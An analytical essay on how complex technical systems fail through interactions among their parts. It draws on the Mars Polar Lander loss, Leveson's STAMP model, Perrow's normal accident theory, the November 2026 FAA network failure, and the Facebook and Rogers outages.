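# Interaction failures in complex systems and what they mean for automated control

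## Component failures and interaction failures

A complex technical system, such as an electricity grid, a computer network or a spacecraft, has many components. A component is any part that engineers treat as one unit, such as a server, a router, a program or a human operator. Components depend on one another to work, and they also affect each other in ways that nobody planned. An interaction failure is a failure of the whole system that arises from how its components affect one another, whether or not any of them is also faulty. Engineers, sociologists and physicians who have written about such failures disagree about how far good design can prevent them.

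Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, fell silent as planned on 3 December 1999, minutes before it entered the Martian atmosphere, and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the descent engines probably shut down about 40 metres above the ground because the software had recorded a false signal from the landing legs as a touchdown. The board saw "little doubt" about this cause but could not exclude others, because the project had saved money by sending the lander without any means of transmitting data during the descent.

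According to the report's software chapter, each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor that switched on when the foot met the ground. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and counted two "on" readings in a row from any one leg as a touchdown. The engines then had to stop within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. But the legs also jolted their sensors when they sprang open, some 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In ground tests the jolt typically produced a pulse of 5 to 33 milliseconds. A pulse always gave two "on" readings in a row if it lasted 20 milliseconds or more, and sometimes did if it lasted between 10 and 20.

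The software stored the result in a variable and never cleared it. About a minute later the radar detected the 40-metre mark, below which a touchdown signal could stop the engines. The program then checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. None was, because the pulse had ended, so the program marked the sensors as healthy. Shutdown required a healthy sensor, permission to act and a recorded touchdown, and the program now had all three. The lander would have dropped the rest of the way and hit the surface at 20 to 22 metres per second. JPL reports that two later leg deployments on a similar lander built for 2001, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures, would each have cut the engines early. Spaceflight Now reported four trips in five tests on the same lander. Its engineers fixed the problem with one line of code that resets the variable.

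Whether any component was faulty depends on which document one checks it against. The system requirements forbade any use of the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40. Somebody left this rule out when copying the requirements into the software specification, so the program complied with its specification but violated the system requirements. The review board and Nancy Leveson agree on these facts but classify the loss differently. The board speaks of "software errors", while Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) counts the loss among accidents in which every component met its specified requirements.

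Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the case to distinguish reliability from safety, which people confuse in ordinary speech. Reliability is the probability that a component behaves as its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from accidents, meaning unplanned events that end in a loss. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench but not its safety, which depends on what flows through the valve and what the rest of the plant does when it opens. The two can even conflict. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable, but may prevent an accident if the procedure is wrong for the situation.

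### What an analysis of components leaves out

Reliability engineering starts from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose a system needs all 100 of its components, and each works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The system then works 0.999^100 of the time, or about 90.5%, which makes it much less reliable than any of its parts. Adding an independent spare for each component raises this to about 99.99%, because the system then stops only when a component and its spare are down at the same time.

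The same 100 components form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2). Most pairs in a real system hardly affect each other, so 4,950 is the number of pairs to check and a poor guide to the number of dangers. The count also omits effects that need three components, and 100 components form 161,700 triples. Other effects depend on timing. On Mars Polar Lander, the leg and the program could cause harm together only if the pulse lasted long enough to span two readings.

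Assuming that components fail independently can also produce misleading risk estimates. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on one flight out of Miami, after mechanics fitted new oil plugs to all three without their sealing rings. If engines failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be the chance of losing one, cubed, but that calculation is invalid when the same mistake is repeated on every engine.

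Adding backup parts or safety features also creates new interactions that can cause failures. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. According to Leveson, every software problem found in the flight tests came from the extra program that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

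Engineers have methods that go beyond multiplying probabilities. In failure modes and effects analysis, they consider how each part could fail and what would follow. To build a fault tree, they work back from a loss to the combinations of events that could produce it. Leveson objects that both methods direct attention to things that break. A program does not wear out or snap, and she considers the "Software Fails" box found in many fault trees useless because it doesn't specify what the program would do or when.

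The Mars Polar Lander record only partly supports her. In the autumn of 1999, after NASA had lost a sister craft, JPL assembled more than 50 senior specialists, who drew up a fault tree for the landing. The tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, so the method identified the right hazard. The specialists then accepted a description of the software and its tests from Lockheed Martin, the company that built the lander, and had no remaining concerns. Their mistake was to accept an account of how the program was meant to behave when nobody had tested the program with a pulse from a real leg.

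### Perrow and Cook: failures that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems, no amount of examination would reveal every possible interaction failure. He developed what is usually called normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the potential for interactions that nobody planned or expected and that operators cannot see, or cannot understand in time. Coupling is how quickly and strongly a change in one component affects others. The touchdown logic on Mars Polar Lander was very tightly coupled, because only 50 milliseconds separated a signal from an irreversible action, and nobody on Earth could intervene in that time.

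Perrow argued that small, independent failures in an interactively complex system will sooner or later combine in a way that no designer foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone has understood them, often as a cascade, in which each failure makes the next more likely. The usual remedy is to add backups and safety devices, but these add components and therefore interactions, and they encourage people to take more risk. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design. He concluded that society should not build such a system at all if an accident of this kind would be catastrophic.

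Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two properties but reject his conclusion. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which is among the least effective. Designers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unneeded functions, loosen the coupling, or shape plugs so that a technician cannot connect the wrong ones. Several of these changes make a system simpler. Prevention also does not require foreseeing every combination of events. A ship carries lifeboats, for example, even though nobody has listed every way it might sink. They add that Perrow, like the reliability engineers, assumed that an accident begins with something failing.

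These objections refute the claim that every safety measure adds complexity, but they are weaker against Perrow's prediction about the systems people actually build. Dulac and colleagues themselves say that designers choose tight coupling because it brings more functions and greater efficiency, and an owner who wants those will often accept more risk to get them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much risk is acceptable, which engineers can inform but cannot settle. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because it holds that accidents are inevitable without giving a rate, and so is compatible with a long period without accidents.

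Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago who studied patient safety, reached a related view in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He observes that hazardous systems have backup equipment, training, rules, and staff who notice problems, so a single failure seldom gets past all these defences. A catastrophe requires several small failures to combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. The system also always contains latent defects, which have no effect until particular conditions occur. Owners leave many of them in place because removing them costs money and because it is hard to see before an accident how a given defect could matter. Each new technology or repair changes the set of defects, so a fix for the last accident may prevent little and may even make the system more tightly coupled.

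Cook therefore concludes that an investigator who names a single "root cause" is meeting a social need for blame. Leveson illustrates the point with the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. A pilot who wanted the radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. She lists seven explanations for this one step, including haste in the cockpit, charts that labelled the beacon differently from the computer, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each explains the turn completely, and which one is called "the cause" depends on who is writing.

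Cook's treatise is a list of eighteen short propositions with no incident counts, so it cannot establish how regularly catastrophes need several failures. Mars Polar Lander fits his pattern if its years of development are included. Engineers saw the false pulse in a leg test on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later a group reviewed the touchdown code line by line, without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 a test of the legs with the flight software running could have exposed the problem, but technicians had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing. They corrected the wiring, pushed on the footpads and saw the signal appear, but did not repeat the deployment. During the descent, the software had no second check on whether the lander had landed, so one wrong value was enough to make it conclude that it had. The layers of defence that Cook describes were reviews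 and tests carried out before launch.

### Accidents as inadequate control

An accident at a chemical plant in England, which Leveson takes from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, goes further than Cook's account. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. One day, when the computer had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls unchanged. The flow of cooling water therefore stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents blew out through the relief valve.

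Leveson counts no component failures here. Low oil in a gearbox may be a fault, but it did not affect the reactor, and every component that did affect it worked as specified. More reliable parts would not have helped. The plant lacked a rule connecting two of its parts: water must flow whenever catalyst does. For the programmers, this means that the software must always open the water valve first.

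Leveson calls such a rule a safety constraint, and she built an accident model around it called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens when a system's controls fail to enforce its safety constraints, whether the disturbance comes from a broken part, from outside the system, or from interactions among working parts. The basic unit is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts to change a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its estimate of the process's current state, and chooses its next action based on that model.

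On Mars Polar Lander, the controller was the flight software, the process was the descent, and the actions were commands to the engines. Feedback came from the radar and the leg sensors. The process model included the stored variable for touchdown. That variable was incorrect for the last minute of the descent, and the software then issued a command that would have been right if the variable had been correct. In the lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson treats this mismatch between the model and the real process as a general source of accidents.

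A loop can also fail at other points. The controller may have a correct model and still choose a bad action, as the reactor computer did when it followed its instructions. Equipment may carry out an action late or incompletely. The feedback may measure the wrong thing. Leveson cites Three Mile Island, where a control room signal showed that power had reached a valve, and operators took it to mean that the valve had moved. A person who supervises an automatic controller needs a model of the automation as well as a model of the process. The pilots near Cali had a wrong model of how their computer labelled beacons.

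Control loops also form a hierarchy. Managers control designers, and regulators control companies, through budgets, standards and reviews, and they get feedback from test results and incident reports. JPL found that the Mars Polar Lander project had about half the budget of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier and no more difficult mission. Many of the development staff worked 60 hours a week, a few worked 80, and many key technical areas had only one person each. The software designers needed the leg engineers' test results as feedback but apparently never received them. A safety measure also contributed to the failure. The software started sampling the sensors before entry, long before it needed them, because sudden changes in processor load had caused problems on earlier missions.

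STAMP's definition is broad enough to fit any accident after the event, so it rules out very little as a claim about what causes accidents. Leveson, for example, describes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a failure to control the release of hot gas, where most people would say that a rubber seal had failed. STAMP is better judged as a guide to questions, by whether it helps engineers find hazards they would otherwise miss. Leveson reports that an assessment of an American missile defence system using STPA, a hazard analysis method she derived from STAMP, found so many routes to an accidental launch that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these routes, she reports, all components operated exactly as intended. This is the right kind of evidence for judging STAMP, but it comes from the model's author.

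### Organisations with few accidents

Perrow also had opponents within his own field, the study of organisations. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick pointed to organisations that run hazardous, fast-moving operations and seldom have a serious accident. They had studied two US Navy aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. If complexity and tight coupling made accidents inevitable, these organisations should have had many more.

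The researchers called them high-reliability organisations and attributed their record to a few practices. Leaders and staff treat safety and performance as equal goals. People learn from near misses, simulations and stories, because waiting to learn from disasters would be too dangerous. Authority is normally centralised but passes to the people on the spot in a crisis, so the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may call off a landing. People also check each other's work, and at least three of them are involved in setting the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

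Dulac and colleagues reply, first, that the school's definition is too generous. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Almost any operating airline or chemical plant would meet this definition. A fair comparison would use accidents per unit of activity, and they say carrier landings do rather badly on that measure, though they give no figures.

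Critics of the high-reliability school mainly object that it studied the wrong systems. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the airspace into sectors with strictly limited handovers and keeping enough distance between aircraft for a controller to notice and correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. La Porte and Consolini wrote that such organisations decide with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which is the opposite of interactive complexity. The critics contrast these systems with the space shuttle, which at times flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among some 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it. In such a system, one person's decision to take charge of a problem may conflict with someone else's, so the freedom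 to act that works well on a flight deck becomes a hazard.

The objection is a strong reason not to copy an aircraft carrier's habits in a chemical plant, but it is weaker as a defence of Perrow. If designers made air traffic control safe by loosening its coupling, then people can choose how tightly a system is coupled, and his pessimism applies only where they choose tight coupling. The high-reliability researchers can also claim some of the credit, because people have to maintain the spacing between aircraft by refusing extra flights at busy times. Perrow's two properties also have no unit of measurement, so there is a risk of calling a system loosely coupled because it has been safe.

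Loose coupling is a property of particular dependencies. Two airspace sectors may keep their aircraft well apart and hand them over by strict rules, but both can still stop working in the same minute if they receive radar data and flight plans over the same network and it fails.

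## The air traffic control network failure of November 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted nearly all departures in the country for more than four hours because radar and radio signals had become unreliable at 17 of its 22 en-route centres. Each centre directs high-altitude aircraft in its own part of the airspace, but all of them depend on one telecommunications network. The trouble began when a contractor installed a single device at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The companies and officials involved agree on most of what happened that day but disagree about the cause.

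### A routine upgrade

The network carries radar data and controllers' conversations with pilots between FAA sites. L3Harris, a defence contractor, owns it and has run it for more than two decades. Parts of it still use time-division multiplexing, an older method that gives each connection a fixed, repeating time slot on a line. Newer networks split data into labelled packets that share a line, and routers use the labels to forward them. L3Harris is replacing the network's copper lines with fibre-optic ones. After the switch, a site that keeps its old equipment needs a device to translate between the two methods.

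The device for El Dorado came from Juniper Networks, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The FAA says these devices replace Cisco routers made in 2001 and due for replacement in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026). L3Harris plans to convert more than 3,600 routers. It had installed 400 of the new devices, but only 69 were in operation, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

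The FAA had some reason to regard the work as routine. A year of tests had preceded the first installation, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*, and 68 devices had gone into service without trouble. But 68 successes are weak evidence against a rare failure. If each installation had an independent 1% chance of flooding the network, there would still be about a 50% chance of completing 68 without a flood (0.99^68 ≈ 0.50), and 3,600 installations would cause about 36 floods on average.

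### How the flood spread

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress his account on 1 December. An L3Harris technician first tried to install the device on 21 October, failed, and suspended the work. He returned on 13 November and again had difficulty. The main fibre line had an undetected fault, and the unstable connection kept the device from configuring itself properly. The technician did not know this and, in Bedford's words, "ultimately forced it through". This caused what Bedford called a "cascading event" on the backup copper line, which sent a flood of signals across the network.

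The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* reports that staff at the Indianapolis centre noticed it first, when they had difficulty talking to flight crews. The FAA could not identify the root cause and ordered the ground stop at 3:54. It lifted the order at 8:15, after 4 hours and 21 minutes. Reports of a stop of "nearly five hours" seem to count from the first signs of trouble. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

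Rebecca Guy, the FAA's technology chief, said that two sites were making about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, though her wording leaves unclear whether that figure is for each site or for both together. That rate, 200 to 250 attempts a second, is a very small load for a modern network. The sites were El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had installed new equipment about three weeks earlier. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the Texas equipment began to flood the network when the Arkansas device came on, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*.

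A small flood could reach distant centres because of a function that the FAA calls broadcasting and HPE calls multicasting. An ordinary packet goes to one address, but a broadcast message goes to every device in a network or a section of it, and a multicast message goes to every device in a chosen group. The equipment along the way makes the copies. If a site divides 250 messages a second equally among 100 routers, each router gets 2.5 a second. If it broadcasts them, each router gets all 250 and the network has to deliver 25,000 a second, however small the site is and however far away the routers are.

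A router spends processing time on each connection attempt, even one it refuses. The flood overwhelmed the older routers that direct radar and voice traffic, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. Excess traffic can therefore cut off a site as effectively as the loss of a route (the entry that tells network equipment where to send traffic), which disconnected Facebook in 2021. Duffy also spoke of a "loop of data", in which the same messages kept circulating. A loop makes a flood worse because routers handle each message more than once. The public accounts do not establish which path the messages took.

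Backups gave less protection than usual. When a radio frequency fails, the FAA can normally switch to a backup within 60 seconds, as Scribner notes in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (2026). On 13 November, controllers reported intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines. A second line adds little safety if the same flood can reach it. At El Dorado, the flood even travelled over a backup line.

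L3Harris ended the instability by blocking traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, the source of the flood. To do this, the engineers needed to know where the messages came from, but not why the devices had misbehaved. The FAA also reported that the broadcasting function was now off on the devices at both sites and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. This reduced the chance that another site would start a flood. Messages circulating entirely among other routers would have continued after L3Harris blocked the two sites, so Duffy's loop, if there was one, must either have passed through one of them or have needed a steady supply of new messages from them.

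### The competing explanations

In a statement of 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed "an incompatibility between two different types of network routers". It said a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit had "compounded" the problem. The company said it had asked "the router manufacturer" to modify its software, but did not name the manufacturer or either type of router.

Two devices can be incompatible even though each meets its specification, because each specification covers only one device. In an invented example, a new device might be allowed to repeat an unanswered connection attempt 250 times a second, while an old router must examine every attempt and can handle only 100 a second. Both would pass their own tests. The router would be overwhelmed only when an engineer connected the two and something, such as a bad line, prevented an answer. The missing rule is one for the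 whole network, such as a limit on how many messages one site may send to the others. The English chemical plant that Leveson describes lacked a similar rule linking catalyst to cooling water. A year of tests on the new device could miss the problem unless the engineers also connected an old router, a faulty fibre line and a copper backup.

HPE denies that its product failed. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, said that the device was a "circuit-to-packet" platform, not a router, and that it had multicasting switched on although the job did not require it (Burke, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*, 2026). After the L3Harris statement, HPE added that the device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail" (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). A device can follow its settings perfectly when those settings are wrong for the network, so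 HPE and L3Harris could both be right about the flood itself.

They do disagree about what L3Harris's statement refers to. HPE said it does not make the "router" for which L3Harris had requested new software. That alone would not rule out a change to HPE's own device, which HPE denies is a router. But HPE also told the Associated Press that nobody had asked it to update its software. Cisco, which made the older routers and has not commented, is the obvious remaining candidate. L3Harris would not tell Burke which company it meant, or whether it was counting the Juniper device as a router.

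Bedford blamed the failure on "a bad installation and a bad configuration", but he thought it also revealed a "design flaw" in the network. He said neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed the flaw until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". These were probably the faulty fibre, the forced configuration and the copper backup. Bedford was describing the kind of latent defect that Cook expects in any complex system.

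Duffy was blunter the next day, telling a Senate subcommittee, "This was our vendor's error." He said that the router was sound, but that L3Harris had configured and placed it in a way that made messages circulate and overwhelm the network. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* points out that this differs from Bedford's emphasis on the flawed fibre line. Duffy conceded that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better.

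L3Harris, HPE and Duffy all have money at stake. L3Harris has a contract worth $1.7 billion, and potentially $3.5 billion, to upgrade the network. On the Monday after the failure, its shares fell 3.3% and HPE's fell 4.5%. Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system, and had said he wanted a new network that L3Harris did not own.

The fibre fault was an ordinary component failure, so the case does not show that a system can fail when every part is sound. But a damaged line to one radio site should have disrupted that one connection at most, and the backup line existed to prevent even that. The fault explains why the installation in Arkansas went wrong, but controllers in Indianapolis had trouble reaching pilots because of how the new device behaved when its line was unstable and how older routers reacted.

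The fibre fault also does not explain what happened at Amarillo, where the equipment had run for about three weeks before it began to send excess traffic when a technician activated a device in another state. If Duffy's sequence is right, one new device had affected another, or both had reacted to the same condition in the network. The FAA reported turning off multicasting on about 60 other devices as a precaution, so it was probably a standard setting in the programme and not one technician's mistake. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* says that multicasting was on by default, but other accounts do not confirm this. If it was, HPE, which chose the default, would share responsibility with L3Harris, which did not change it.

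The ground stop would probably not have happened if the fibre had been sound, if the technician had stopped work as he did in October, if multicasting had been off, or if the older routers had limited the messages they accepted from one site. Anyone who counts outages by cause therefore has to decide which of these to record. The remedies differ more clearly in how much they protect. Repairing the fibre protects one site, and turning off multicasting protects the network from one kind of flood. A limit at the receiving routers would also protect it from floods that start for other reasons. This favours Bedford's explanation over Duffy's as a guide to repair, although it leaves Amarillo unexplained.

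The FAA planned the work using a mistaken picture of the network. Asked why it took place on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy said his department had seen El Dorado as "a very remote location" with little or no effect on national airspace. The agency generally scheduled work at major facilities for the night and at remote sites for the day. It had judged risk by what a site did for air traffic, when it should have considered what else the site could reach through the network.

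Supervision on the day is also in dispute. Bedford said an FAA technician had monitored the installation and that the agency had assessed the risk beforehand. Sources told CNN that the technician "was only there to unlock the door", according to an extract in Drudge Retort's *Sources Dispute FAA's Account of Oversight*. If they are right, the FAA had no one present who could have questioned the decision to force the installation through.

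### Cancellations and unfinished investigations

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November, including 9,082 by major airlines, and said that the ground stop did not cause all of them. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted fewer cancellations, 9,132, and 7,030 delays, according to Military + Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The total of more than 18,000 cancellations in The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* covers three days. The disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers.

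By early December the FAA had only a preliminary analysis of the root cause. It had suspended further installations of the Juniper device and was checking the rest of the network for similar weaknesses. L3Harris was waiting for the software change it had requested. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that on 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris managed the network and to audit the FAA's oversight of the company. The preliminary review had raised questions about the company's testing before installation, its work on site and its monitoring.

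Duffy said that L3Harris had not handed over the network logs for 13 November and that he could not obtain them because the company owned them. L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access and that agency officials had begun reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Bedford told reporters that the FAA had still not been able to interview the technician.

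## Missing routes: the Facebook outage of 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. The company, which renamed itself Meta later that month, had disconnected its own data centres during routine maintenance. Facebook's name servers, which other computers use to find it, were still running, but other networks had lost the routes to them. The FAA's routers, by contrast, failed because they received too many messages.

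### How BGP and DNS work

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, which exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. The neighbours add their own identifying numbers and pass the announcement on, so a distant router receives a list of the networks a packet would cross. In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx give an example in which a packet can cross either three networks or five. Routers normally use the shorter path and switch to the longer one if the shorter one fails. If a network withdraws its route to a block of addresses and no other path exists, routers elsewhere discard packets for those addresses.

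The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that packets need. A phone sends the name to a resolver, a server that its internet provider usually runs. The resolver returns a stored answer if it has a recent one. Otherwise it queries an authoritative name server, which belongs to the owner of the name. If no name server replies, the resolver returns an error and the user cannot connect, even if the website is working. A lookup can also fail because the name server holds an empty record, as happened at Amazon in October 2025.

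DNS depends on BGP because a resolver needs a route to the name server before it can query it. Stored answers hide a lost route only until they expire. Facebook had set the answers for one of its main addresses to expire after 60 seconds, so its users noticed the outage almost at once.

### From one command to no routes

Facebook's backbone is a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. It links the large data centres, where the company stores its data, to smaller sites, where its network connects to outside carriers. Meta's *10x backbone* (2025) calls these smaller sites points of presence. When someone opened the app, the phone contacted the nearest small site, which fetched the data from a data centre over the backbone. The small sites also answered DNS queries.

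Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a fibre or update a router. According to *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021), someone doing such a job issued a command meant to assess the whole backbone's available capacity. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such mistakes, but a bug in the tool let the command through.

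Facebook has not explained what the command or the bug was. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add. The best clue is the title of a talk by a Meta engineer, Richard's *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022). Engineers drain a router by moving its traffic elsewhere before they work on it. Draining one router is safe because others take over its traffic. If the command drained all the backbone routers at once, as the title implies, the traffic had nowhere to go.

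Each of Facebook's name servers was set to stop announcing its own addresses through BGP if it could not reach the data centres. With the backbone down, none of them could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew their routes. Martinho and Strickx of Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, saw a burst of route changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. Their resolver could not find facebook.com from about 15:50 until 21:20.

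The withdrawals explain only part of the outage. Martinho and Strickx show that two blocks of 512 addresses, which contained name servers, had vanished from the routing tables. But one of them lay inside a larger block of 32,768 addresses that still had a route, so packets for its name servers could presumably reach the edge of Facebook's network, but no further. The apps would have failed even if DNS had kept working, because every request for data had to cross the backbone. In its *facebook outage analysis*, the network monitoring company ThousandEyes likewise concludes from the length of the outage that more than DNS had failed.

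The loss of DNS broke many of the tools that Facebook's own engineers used to investigate faults. It also increased the load on other companies, because apps retried failed lookups and people kept reloading pages. Martinho and Strickx report that resolvers worldwide handled 30 times as many queries as usual.

### A rule that suits one site

The withdrawal rule makes sense when one site has a problem. Facebook's name servers used anycast, in which several sites announce the same block of addresses and BGP takes each user to a nearby one. A server that has lost contact with the data centres may be giving out old addresses. If it withdraws its route, users reach another site, usually without noticing.

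Suppose a company has 20 such sites and each is cut off 1% of the time. If the outages were independent, the probability of all 20 being cut off together would be 0.01^20, or 1 in 10^40. But if the sites share a backbone that fails for six hours once in ten years, they are all cut off about 0.007% of the time, and the backbone accounts for practically all of the risk of a total outage. Treating the sites as independent is the same mistake as treating the L-1011 airliner's three engines as independent.

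In Leveson's terms, each name server was a controller, and its feedback was whether it could reach a data centre. The rule's process model assumed that a server without a connection had a problem at its own site and that the other sites were healthy. A server gets the same feedback when every site is cut off, so it could not tell the two situations apart. The next day, a network operator wrote on a mailing list, in *Better description of what happened*, that withdrawal makes sense for a single node but not when the entire fleet does it. After rereading Facebook's report, the operator thought that withdrawing routes had arguably been right with the backbone down, but that losing the name servers was clearly a problem. A fix would be tricky, because a company does want to remove a name server that is giving wrong answers.

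BGP allows a milder response, in which a site repeats its network's number several times in the announcement. This makes the path look long, so other networks tend to use it only when they have nothing better. If one site does this, most of its traffic moves elsewhere, but if every site does it, all the paths look equally long and the queries keep arriving. The drawback is that a faulty server stays reachable as a last resort. In October 2021 this would not have restored the apps, but it might have kept DNS working for some of the engineers' tools and spared other companies' resolvers. In its report, Facebook promises better testing and drills but does not mention changing the rule.

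The outage began with two faults, the mistaken command and the bug in the audit tool. The name servers worked as designed. Outside measurements confirm the route withdrawals, but Facebook's own account is the only evidence of what happened inside the backbone. Facebook's first statement (2021) gave a single root cause, "a faulty configuration change". APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes* finds nothing unusual in that, since configuration changes are the most common cause of service faults. The configuration change also explains little about why the repair took so long.

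### Repairing a network without the network

Facebook's engineers normally reached their routers over the company network, which was down. Their out-of-band access, a separate way in for emergencies, was also down, and the report does not explain why. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed both their entry and their work on the equipment, which was hard to modify even by hand. Facebook still defends these precautions, arguing that better security every day is worth a slower recovery from a rare outage.

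Reconnecting the backbone was also dangerous, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of all the traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and caches (stores of recently used data). Facebook's engineers had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which they took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never simulated the loss of the backbone, but they had learned from the drills to add load gradually, and the services came back without another large failure.

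Meta has since looked for recovery tools that depend on the systems they are meant to repair. Meta (2022) described BellJar, which runs infrastructure code under worst-case conditions to find out what it depends on during a recovery. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later near miss that tested this work. It involved a scheduler, a program that starts and stops other programs on Meta's servers. The scheduler keeps its records in a data store, and Meta had mistakenly put one of these stores under the control of the scheduler that depended on it. A software bug then made the scheduler shut down running programs, including its own store. This disabled the scheduler, so engineers could not use it to undo the change as they normally would.

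Engineers recovered by using BellJar's tools to start a copy of the scheduler outside the normal system, with the faulty code switched off. Because Meta releases changes in stages, the bug affected only one data centre, and engineers moved users' traffic to others. Meta already had tools to check for such circular dependencies, but this one got through. Lopreiato and colleagues report that the company then moved the store to a different scheduler and made recovery drills mandatory, since engineers rarely use recovery tools and may make mistakes with them under stress.

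### Rogers: too many routes

On 8 July 2022 the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile, internet and telephone services across the country. The outage lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, traces the outage to the removal of a filter.

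All of Rogers's mobile and fixed-line traffic passed through the same core routers. Adjacent distribution routers held the full table of BGP routes, which has hundreds of thousands of entries. A latent defect in their standard configuration allowed them to copy this table into OSPF, the protocol that shares routes within Rogers's network, and only a filter prevented it. At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time, staff tidying up the configuration deleted the filter from the first router. Core equipment began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 the core routers had received more routes than their memory could hold.

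Rogers had not limited the number of routes a core router would accept, although such limits are a standard precaution. The company pointed to a difference in how routers from its two manufacturers handle route messages. Xona Partners denies that the routers were incompatible and blames the missing safeguards.

The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had initially rated the work as high risk, but by then its risk algorithm had lowered the rating to "Low" because earlier phases had succeeded, so staff could skip laboratory tests and senior approval. A run of successes had also reassured the FAA, but its 68 installations were all of the same kind, whereas the earlier phases of the Rogers upgrade were poor evidence about the effect of deleting this filter.

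Rogers's engineers then had the same difficulty as Facebook's. The network they used to manage the routers ran over the failed core. Their operations centre had no connection through another carrier, and most staff had Rogers phones, so the company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors. The engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they could not read the router logs at first. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and technicians concentrated on the core routers although the fault was in the distribution routers.

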